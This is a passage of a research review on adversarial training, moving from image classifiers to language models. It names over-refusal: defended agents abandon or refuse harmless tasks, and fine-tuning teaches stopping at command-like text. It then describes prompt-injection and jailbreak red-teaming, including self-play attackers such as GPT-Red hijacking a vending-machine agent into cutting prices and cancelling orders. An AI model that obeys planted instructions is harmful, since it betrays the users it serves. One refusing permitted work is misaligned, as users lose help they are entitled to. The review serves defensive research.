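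Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier. A gradient attack then needs more steps to increase the loss, but it still succeeds. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) states the same diagnosis in its title. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released, so the 27.9% and 0.6% scores come from different networks. The released one had almost no resistance to an attack that ran for many steps.

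### Matching the network's own answer

TRADES, another method that compares an image with its altered copy, held up much better. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting a network's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = error on unaltered images + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that are close enough to the boundary between classes for an allowed alteration to change the answer. In their tests, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images and 53.0% of attacked ones, so its boundary error was 40.3%.

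The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + β × max L(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ within the budget

The second term of TRADES compares the network's answer for the altered image with its answer for the original. Suppose a photograph is blurry and the network gives "panda" a probability of 60%. Mixing pushes the altered copy's probability towards 100%. The second term only penalizes a difference between the two answers, so it allows both to be 60%.

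Logit pairing and TRADES also use different attacks in training. Logit pairing alters the image with an ordinary attack, which moves the network's answer away from the correct label. TRADES searches for the alteration that moves the network's answer furthest from its answer for the original image. This difference and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so TRADES adds a little random noise to the image before taking the first step.

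The developer chooses β. If β were very large, training would favour a network that gives every image the same answer. No attack could change that answer, but the network would be useless. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β. As β rose from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

They then compared TRADES with earlier methods, using a larger network, a budget of about 8/255 and a 20-step attack:

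| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Mixing, as in Kurakin and colleagues** | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| **Min-max training, as in Mądry and colleagues** | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| **TRADES, β = 1** | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| **TRADES, β = 6** | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With β = 6, TRADES had almost the same clean accuracy as mixing and 10.7 points more robust accuracy. A 1,000-step attack lowered that robust accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, a far smaller drop than logit pairing had. With β = 1, TRADES did better than both earlier methods on both measures. It also placed first among about 2,000 submissions to a 2018 competition in which other entrants supplied the attacks. But *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that tests can overstate its robustness too.

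These scores are well below today's best, but the comparison with mixing suggests that methods such as free adversarial training may do worse because they ignore which original an altered image came from. The comparison doesn't show exactly how much worse, because TRADES changes the attack as well as the loss. Another advantage of TRADES is that its second term needs no label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

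### Do edited examples teach too little?

For counterfactual pairs, later researchers questioned whether the edits were worth collecting at all. Kaushik and colleagues had found that mixing in edited film reviews improved accuracy on reviews from other sources. The inference data gave a less favourable result in a test by Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on three sets:

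- 1,700 original examples
- the same originals plus their edits, about 8,300 examples in all
- 8,300 unedited examples from SNLI, the dataset that the originals came from

They trained 20 models on each set and tested them on MNLI, whose texts come from other sources. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but these models did no better than those trained on 8,300 unedited examples.

One stress test adds "and false is not true" to every statement, which leaves its meaning unchanged. Models trained with the edits did worse on this test than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. In SNLI, words such as "no" often go with the label "contradiction", and Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened this link.

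Edited examples also add less variety, because they repeat most of the original's words. The set with edits contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an unedited set of the same size. Huang and colleagues concluded that there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example. They still considered edits valuable for testing models.

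*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes another weakness, which Qiu and colleagues took as their starting point. An editor changes only some of the features that matter, and a model trained on the edited examples may neglect the rest. If editors mostly replace words like "good" with words like "terrible", the model may rely on these words alone and misread "This movie is not that good."

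A model with two features shows how this happens. The first feature is an opinion that the editor reverses, and the second is one that the editor leaves alone. The positive original is (1, 1) and the negative edit is (−1, 1). Both weights start at zero, so the model gives each review a 50% chance of being positive. In a training step of size 1, the original changes the weights by (0.5, 0.5) and the edit changes them by (0.5, −0.5). The total is (1, 0), so the model learns nothing from the opinion that the two reviews share. Gradient supervision would not help here, because it also discourages the use of shared features.

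One remedy is to allow looser edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes a program that writes edits without keeping the changes minimal. Film-review classifiers trained with these edits did better on most data from other sources than classifiers trained with crowdworkers' minimal edits. The classifiers trained with crowdworkers' edits still did better on test examples that people had edited.

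Machine-made pairs have also helped models that match images with captions. Adding 20,892 examples from *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) to the training data raised scores even on the ordinary COCO test, although counterfactual data had often lowered scores on such tests. Human annotators' labels for some of these examples didn't match the intended ones, but leaving those examples out made little difference.

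### Comparing each text with its partner

Another remedy is to change the loss. Qiu and colleagues designed PairCFR to make a model use the unedited parts of a text as well as the edited ones. Its contrastive loss acts on the list of numbers with which the model represents each text. It pulls texts with the same label together and pushes texts with different labels apart. For text i and another text p with the same label, the loss is

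−log [ e^(s_ip/τ) / ( e^(s_ip/τ) + the sum of e^(s_in/τ) over all texts n with a different label ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two representations and τ is a setting that controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The program averages this loss over all texts p in the batch and combines it with the ordinary loss in a weighted average.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and a positive review has a similarity of 0.6 to another positive review, 0.8 to its own negative edit and 0.1 to an unrelated negative review. The three exponentials are 3.32, 4.95 and 1.22, so the loss is −log(3.32/9.49) = 1.05. The loss pushes each negative text away in proportion to its exponential, so it pushes the edit about four times as hard as the unrelated review. If training lowers the similarity to the edit from 0.8 to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.60.

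The model has to use the edited words to separate a review from its edited version, but it can separate the review from an unrelated one using anything that differs between them, including features the editor didn't change. Very large batches weaken the method because they contain so many unrelated texts that the edit has little effect on training.

The formula treats the edit like any other text with a different label. Pairing comes in only because PairCFR puts partners in the same batch, so Qiu and colleagues could test its effect by shuffling the batches and keeping the contrastive loss. The table shows average accuracy on data from other sources:

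| Model | Film reviews: mixing | Film reviews: contrastive loss, shuffled | Film reviews: PairCFR | Inference: mixing | Inference: contrastive loss, shuffled | Inference: PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | 86.3% | 87.2% | 87.7% | 52.7% | 54.2% | 55.6% |
| **RoBERTa** | 87.7% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 63.8% | 65.3% | 66.8% |
| **Sentence model** | 85.1% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
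| **T5** | 88.1% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 63.7% | 64.1% | 65.0% |

PairCFR did better than mixing in all eight comparisons. The overall average was 72.4% with mixing, 73.3% with the contrastive loss on shuffled batches, and 74.2% with PairCFR, so keeping the pairs together accounts for about half of the gain. Gradient supervision had averaged no higher than mixing on the same data.

A contrastive loss can also work without any counterfactual data. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues tested a method that makes label-preserving copies by translating each text into another language and back. With the same number of training examples, RoBERTa reached 89.3% on film reviews and 65.9% on inference, within a point of PairCFR and ahead of plain mixing with edits. The edits mattered more for BERT, which reached 85.8% and 52.4% with the translated copies.

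PairCFR reversed much of the accuracy loss that Huang and colleagues had found. On the stress test with the added negation, RoBERTa scored 52.5% without edits, 45.8% with mixing and 55.2% with PairCFR. BERT's scores, in the same order, were 41.0%, 35.4% and 39.2%. But on the ordinary SNLI test, both networks scored about three points higher when trained without edits than with PairCFR.

Training on several different edits of each original also helped. T5 trained with PairCFR averaged 58.6% on inference data from other sources with one edit per original, and 64.5% with four. Part of this gain came from the training set growing from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, but T5 trained on 20,000 unedited examples scored only 61.2%.

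### Questions that differ by one word

Reading comprehension data already contains pairs, because people often ask several questions about one passage. *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension* (2021) groups closely related questions and their answers into bundles. For example, one bundle contains "Which animal is faster, turtle or hare?" and "Which animal is slower, turtle or hare?" Simple rules can generate the second question from the first by swapping the adjective, which also changes the answer.

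The most successful loss in the study asks which question in the bundle an answer belongs to:

−log [ p(a | q) / the sum of p(a | q″) over all questions q″ in the bundle ]

where p(a | q) is the probability that the model gives to answer a for question q. Suppose the model overlooks the changed word and gives "hare" a probability of 0.9 for both questions. The loss for the "faster" question is −log(0.9/1.8) = 0.69. It would be the same if both probabilities were 0.5, so the model cannot lower this loss by becoming more confident. It has to treat the two questions differently. If the probability of "hare" falls to 0.1 for the "slower" question, the loss falls to 0.11.

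The experiments used T5-large on questions that compare two things. Training on the original questions gave 70.8% exactly correct answers on the test set, and mixing in the generated questions raised this to 73.9%. Five versions of the bundle loss scored between 74.1% and 77.1%, and the loss above scored highest. The difference was larger on a stricter measure, which counts a bundle only if the model answers every question in it correctly. On this measure, mixing scored 76.7% on the development set and the best bundle loss scored 87.3%.

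The ROPES dataset gives a cleaner test of pairing because it already contains pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, and a program only had to find them by their shared words. Ordinary training and bundle training therefore used the same questions, but only bundle training used the pairing. This raised accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6% on the development set, but only from 56.7% to 60.5% on the test set, which differs a great deal from the training data.

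Close pairs seem to be essential. Quoref, another reading dataset, has few of them, so its bundles contained alternative answers sampled from the model. Most of these were ungrammatical variants of the model's first choice. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.0%, which could easily be chance.

### When a small change alters the label

Adversarial training assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label, but counterfactual pairs show that small changes sometimes do. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the case where the same budget allows both changes that alter the correct label and changes that don't.

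Tramèr and colleagues reversed the usual attack by altering images slightly so that people would label them differently but the model's answer stayed the same. The attack worked on some of the most robust networks of the time, including networks whose answers provably stayed the same under any change up to a set size. Because the correct label had changed, the proof guaranteed that these networks' answers on these images were wrong. Defending networks against the usual attack made them more vulnerable to the reverse one.

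The conflict depends on the distance D between an image and its counterfactual partner. If the budget is at least D, the partner is one of the allowed alterations of the original, so adversarial training requires the model to give it the original's label, which is wrong. The conflict starts at a budget of D/2, because the attacker can then move both images to the midpoint between them, and the model is trained to give a single image two different labels.

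Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem partly to the datasets, which contain some features that are too robust. A network can score well under attack by relying on one of these features alone, so training doesn't push it to learn the finer details people use to decide the label.

Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, looked for this effect in ordinary photographs. They used a diffusion model to turn each of 10,000 training images into images of every class in the dataset, changing as little as possible. This gave 200,000 altered images each for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Networks without adversarial training classified most of them as the intended class, which suggests that the changes did alter what the images showed.

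Adversarially trained networks did very poorly on the images that had changed class, and often gave them the original's label. They made this mistake more often when trained with a larger budget. They also misclassified some of their unaltered training images, mainly those close to their counterfactual partners. At the larger training budgets, the distance between partners accounted for 39% of the variation in confidence on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN.

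Ilyas and colleagues had attributed the loss of clean accuracy to useful patterns that people don't notice. Yeats and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training also removes some features that people see and use.

On SVHN, training failed completely once the attacker's budget reached 0.5. Many of the counterfactual pairs there were about 1 apart, so an attacker with that budget can reach the midpoint between the two images. Yeats and colleagues suggest that the two facts are connected but did not test this. They used only one network design and one kind of attack, and the diffusion model sometimes failed to change the digit in the SVHN images.

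A developer who has both kinds of pair could use the counterfactual pairs to choose the budget, keeping it below half the distance between the closest partners. Some images will have a partner so close that this leaves almost no budget. The developer could give those images a smaller budget than the rest, but this would provide less protection against attacks.

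## How are language models trained on attacks and hard requests today?

OpenAI now trains its language models on attacks written by another language model, and it reports large gains in resistance. Experiments with smaller open models suggest that the variety of these attacks may matter more than their number. Training on attacks can make a model worse at handling legitimate requests, much as adversarial training lowers image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images.

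### Attacks and honest requests

An assistant such as ChatGPT receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and outside material, such as emails and web pages, all as text. A prompt injection exploits this by adding instructions that conflict with what the developer or user wants. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read while working for someone else. The danger is greatest with agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, because a hijacked agent can send private files to a stranger.

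A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get help that the model should refuse, such as help with writing malware.

Jailbreaks and indirect injections are both constructed adversarial examples, whether people or machines write them, but they call for different responses. A model can refuse a jailbreak. In an indirect injection, the user's request is still legitimate, so the model has to ignore the planted instructions and finish the task. The correct response is therefore the same whether or not an email contains planted instructions, which makes the two versions of the email a label-preserving pair.

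The counterpart of a hard natural example is an honest request that the model mishandles. Somebody who asks how to kill a frozen program wants help with a computer, and refusing because of the word "kill" is an error called over-refusal. An agent can make a similar error by mistaking "please reply by Friday" in an ordinary email for a prompt injection. A harmless question and a harmful one that share most of their words form a counterfactual pair, because a small change in the text changes the correct response.

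Researchers therefore need two kinds of measurement. The first, attack success rate, is the share of attempts in which an attack makes the model do what the attacker wants. The second, often called benign utility, is the share of users' tasks that the model completes when nobody is attacking, and it corresponds to clean accuracy.

### Stories in which nobody gets hurt

In 2022, people still wrote most of the attacks. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a harmless task to study how to train for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. A language model added a sentence to a short story excerpt, and a classifier was meant to block any continuation in which a character was injured. An injury that the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe.

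They attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each one. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, a form of model-in-the-loop writing. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful descriptions. In the third, the contractors had a tool that used the input gradient to highlight the words that most influenced the classifier's score. The tool also suggested replacements that would lower the score. The three rounds produced 18,910 training examples, which replaced the same number of ordinary ones in a set of 166,210, so about 89% of the set was still original data.

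The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool and from 13 to 26 with it. It did not measurably worsen the classifier's performance on ordinary stories. Among about 100,000 new snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two both before and after adversarial training. With so few failures before the training, this test could hardly have shown an improvement.

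The training did not eliminate failures. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves attacked the classifiers, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. The time needed to find a failure therefore depends on the attacker.

The classifier also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations. This did little harm to the stories, because the story model could write another sentence, and people rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of all harmless questions would be far less useful.

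Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, without success.

### Training an attacker by self-play

Four years later, OpenAI had such a model. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how they trained one to find prompt injections and jailbreaks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The attacker trained at the same time as the models it was attacking, which is called self-play. For an indirect injection, one round of training has six steps:

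1. Choose a task for a defending model, such as searching a set of files, and a place where the attacker may alter what the defender reads.
2. Give the attacker a goal, such as leaking private data, and let it try out attacks on the defender.
3. Check that the attack it finally submits obeys the rules, and give it a score of zero if not.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
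5. Reward the attacker if it reached its goal, and the defender if it resisted and completed the user's task.
6. Update both models.

The procedure has the same structure as the min-max objective for images. In the inner problem, the attacker tries to find a harmful alteration, and in the outer problem, the defender tries to perform well despite it. The attacker is limited by rules about access instead of a perturbation budget. In an indirect injection, for example, the attacker may change one tool result or a few unprotected files, but not the user's request.

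The scoring has to be accurate, because the attacker learns to exploit any mistake in it. In one training environment, the developer's instructions ruled out emojis and other symbols. An attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation, so the defender would have been penalised for a reasonable answer. Filtering for examples that the model gets wrong also concentrates mislabelled ones, because a wrong label makes a correct answer look like a failure.

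Others had trained attackers and defenders together before, and Wallace and colleagues present scale as one of their main advances. They started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computation as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company had earlier used reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent.

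OpenAI now uses GPT‑Red alongside human testers to attack its models. Its post *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that human exercises take a lot of time and cannot supply the volume and variety of attacks that training needs. Wallace and colleagues add that a model trained on a small collection of attacks quickly overfits to their patterns and remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

In a recreation of a public competition, GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. Some of this advantage comes from being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as people when it had to submit a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could try attacks first. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or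 kinds of attack that it would not produce.

GPT-Red also succeeded against a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### How much more robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

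GPT-Red wrote most of the test attacks as well as the training attacks, so a good score could mean that GPT-5.6 had only learned to resist GPT-Red's typical attacks. To guard against this, Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests, so it remained more vulnerable than the figures for the known class of attack suggest.

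GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection that people had written for the competition, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. This is good evidence that the training carried over to attacks written by people. But the attacks were fixed. People had written them against other models and could not revise them when GPT-5.6 resisted.

The comparison with earlier models does not show how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused, because GPT-5.6 may differ from them in other ways and some of them had already trained on attacks from forerunners of GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues isolated the effect better in a smaller experiment, where they trained a small GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model that could not practise on the target, a fixed model that could, and a model that kept learning through self-play. The defender improved fastest and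 became most robust against the attacker that kept learning. This is consistent with the result of the twenty-round writing experiment.

Having several defenders also mattered, because in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against nine fixed models, it found attacks that worked on one model but often failed on the others, which suggests that it had learned to target each model's weaknesses. Nie and colleagues had used several copies of RoBERTa for a similar reason.

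### More attacks or more kinds of attack?

An attacker rewarded for success has little incentive to try anything new once it finds a trick that works. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this lack of variety makes the attacks less useful for training. It used two existing methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train a language model by reinforcement learning to write indirect injections. The researchers ran each method against two small open models, on the same 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and saved every attack that worked.

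They then trained the attacked models on each collection in two ways. One was fine-tuning, which continues training on recorded correct actions. The other was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker. They tested the trained models on 40 tasks from another benchmark, with three attacks not used in training. Two of these attacks could revise their text about 250 times per task. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best, so lower is better. Its last column is for PIPETTE-Red, an attacker that He and colleagues designed to find more varied attacks.

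| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B: working attacks collected** | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| **Attack success after reinforcement learning** | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| **Attack success after fine-tuning** | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| **Llama-8B: working attacks collected** | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| **Attack success after reinforcement learning** | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
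| **Attack success after fine-tuning** | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but training on its attacks left the model more vulnerable in three of the four comparisons. With 40 tasks, each task changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. The largest gap, between 27.5% and 47.5%, is eight tasks, or slightly less than two standard errors if the two results are independent samples. The other three gaps are one or two tasks and could easily be chance. A larger collection therefore doesn't guarantee a more robust model, but these results are weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse for training.

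PIPETTE-Red did best in all four comparisons, although it had also collected the most attacks. Its advantage comes from a reward for new strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers, and a program condenses the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. Another language model then rates how completely the strategies already on the list explain a new attack. With this rating rescaled to a number E between 0 and 1, the extra reward is

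coverage reward = S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A successful attack that the list explains almost completely, with E = 0.9, earns 0.1. One that it explains poorly, with E = 0.2, earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, so the attacker gains nothing by writing nonsense that no strategy explains. The program updates the list regularly, which means that a new strategy soon stops paying.

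RL-Hammer can also reward its attacker for variety, but it measures variety from the text itself. The attacker earned that reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text while reusing the same strategy.

To compare the collections, He and colleagues measured how well each one's strategies explained a family of attacks that none of the attackers had used. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stopped rising early in training, and PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. These results fit the idea that variety makes attacks more useful for training. But nobody has checked the language model's ratings against people's, and the collections differ in size and in how the attackers sampled their attacks. He and colleagues say they have not shown that low variety is the only cause.

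*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes narrow training that helped overall but made one weakness worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a set of fixed attacks and on attacks from RL-Hammer, most of which followed one of two templates. After training, the average success rate of all the fixed attacks left out of training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

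The training method also mattered in that study. When the model also learned to reason about whether each action served the user's task, the average for unseen fixed attacks fell further, from 19.6% to 4.2%. A developer can gain a lot from a better training method without collecting more varied attacks.

An attacker can succeed very often with few techniques. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) built an attacker, AutoPI, that works through a list of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques. They compared it with Climbing the Hill, an attacker that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. With the same amount of computation, Climbing the Hill succeeded in 84.1% of the scenarios and AutoPI in 42.9%. But more than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes used the same technique. Samples of 98 successes included an average of 16.5 different techniques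 for Climbing the Hill and 22.9 for AutoPI.

The measure favours AutoPI because AutoPI searches the same list of techniques that defines the score. On a measure of textual variety that doesn't use the list, another attacker matched or beat AutoPI when all scenarios were counted. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on the attacks, so their results show only that success and variety don't always go together.

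Damianakis and Psounis also review evidence that bears more directly on training. In a study of jailbreaks, models resisted unseen attacks better when their training attacks covered more skills, even though the number of attacks stayed the same. Unlike the PIPETTE study, this one separates the effect of variety from the effect of number. They also report that when Anthropic trained one of its models to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted in. They add that Google DeepMind rewards its automated attacker for new techniques and not for new wordings.

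### When a model becomes too cautious

A defence can lower the attack success rate by refusing more requests or abandoning more tasks, so the rate can be misleading on its own. In tests by He and colleagues, PromptGuard, a separate classifier that discards text it flags as suspicious, reduced the success of one attack on Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 0.2%. But the agent completed only 16.2% of users' tasks under that attack, compared with 31.9% without a defence, because the discarded text often contained information the agent needed.

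Training on attacks can have a similar cost even when nobody is attacking. The PIPETTE study measured benign utility on 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email and bank payments, before and after adversarial training:

| Model and source of attacks | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer** | 61.9% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| **Qwen3-4B, PISmith** | 61.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
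| **Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red** | 61.9% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| **Llama-8B, RL-Hammer** | 40.2% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| **Llama-8B, PISmith** | 40.2% | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| **Llama-8B, PIPETTE-Red** | 40.2% | 35.1% | 29.9% |

Every combination lowered benign utility, and fine-tuning always lowered it more than reinforcement learning. The most robust models in the earlier table were therefore not always the most useful. For example, Llama-8B resisted attacks better after fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks than after reinforcement learning, but it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

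He and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning teaches a model to stop whenever a document contains a sentence that sounds like a command. Fine-tuning uses recorded actions, so the model gets no feedback on its own mistakes, such as abandoning a harmless task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and gets no reward if it gives up. The losses were also smaller with PIPETTE-Red's attacks in seven of eight comparisons with the other two collections. The exception was PISmith with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B.

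All of these runs mixed ordinary tasks into the training data, which did not fully prevent the loss. Because no run left those tasks out, the results don't show how much worse the loss would have been without them. None of the runs included harmless requests chosen because they look harmful, so the results also don't show whether training on such requests reduces over-refusal.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on tasks designed to detect over-refusal. It reports that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected and concludes that the model had not become robust by refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI's post gives no scores for these tests, so outsiders cannot judge the size of any effect.

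### Learning from clean and attacked versions

A developer who inserts an attack into a document has the document both with and without the attack, so creating label-preserving pairs takes no extra work. The PIPETTE study describes three earlier defences that use such data in different ways.

StruQ fine-tunes the model to give the correct answer to the clean input when it sees the attacked one. Its loss is

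−log p(y | x′)

where x′ is the attacked input and y the answer that fits the clean one. The clean version supplies the answer, and from then on each example stands alone, as in mixing.

SecAlign compares two answers to the same attacked input, one that serves the user and one that obeys the attacker. A common loss for this kind of training, direct preference optimization, is

−log σ( β × [G(good answer) − G(hijacked answer)] )

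G is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 if G is the same for both answers. If G is 1 for the good answer and −1 for the hijacked one, the loss is 0.13. The loss falls only when G rises for the good answer relative to the hijacked one. However, the loss compares two outputs, not a clean input and its attacked version.

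SecOPD compares the clean and attacked versions of an input, much as TRADES does for images. The model answers the attacked version, and a teacher model that sees the clean version supplies the probabilities the model should have given to each word. The model also learns from answers it wrote itself, so SecOPD differs from StruQ in both the comparison and the source of the answers.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applies the idea behind consistency regularization to prompts. It trains a model to respond to a prompt that contains an irrelevant addition as it would to the plain prompt. The addition might be the user's opinion, which can lead to sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), or jailbreak text wrapped around a request. The model produces its own target answers, so developers don't have to write them, and the answers don't go out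 of date as the model changes.

The paper compares two versions of the method, one that makes the model's outputs consistent and one that makes its internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) consistent. Matching the outputs defended better against jailbreaks, while matching the activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. Both versions use the pairs, so comparing them does not show what pairing adds.

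The published tests of SecAlign and SecOPD don't isolate it either. In tests by He and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign, SecAlign's successor, lowered the success rate of their strongest attack on Llama-8B from 17.5% to 12.5%. SecOPD lowered it from 70% to 30% on Qwen3.6-27B. The second drop is much larger, but the models differ in size and in how vulnerable they were at the start. Meta-SecAlign's drop amounts to only two of the 40 test tasks.

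One comparison in the PIPETTE study comes closer. Its full training method scores each word of the model's answer by asking how likely the same model would have been to write it under two opposite instructions:

word score = log [ p(word | told to ignore the attack) / p(word | told to obey it) ]

If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 1.79, and training makes the word more likely. If they are reversed, the score is −1.79. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with and without this score, on the same attacks and for the same number of steps. Adding the score lowered the success rate of an unseen attack from 2.4% to 1.4% and raised benign utility from 60.8% to 64.9%, a gain of four tasks out of 97.

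This isolates the word score, but the score compares two instructions about one attacked input and never uses the clean version. To measure how much the clean version helps, a developer could train the same model in two separate runs on the same attacked inputs, one with fixed answers and one with a loss that compares each input with its clean version. A third run could pair each input with the wrong clean version as a control, like the random pairs that Teney and colleagues used.

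Consistency training is suitable only when the added text should not change the model's response. If a developer applied it to a harmless question and a harmful one with similar wording, the model would learn to treat them alike, and would either refuse the harmless question or answer the harmful one.
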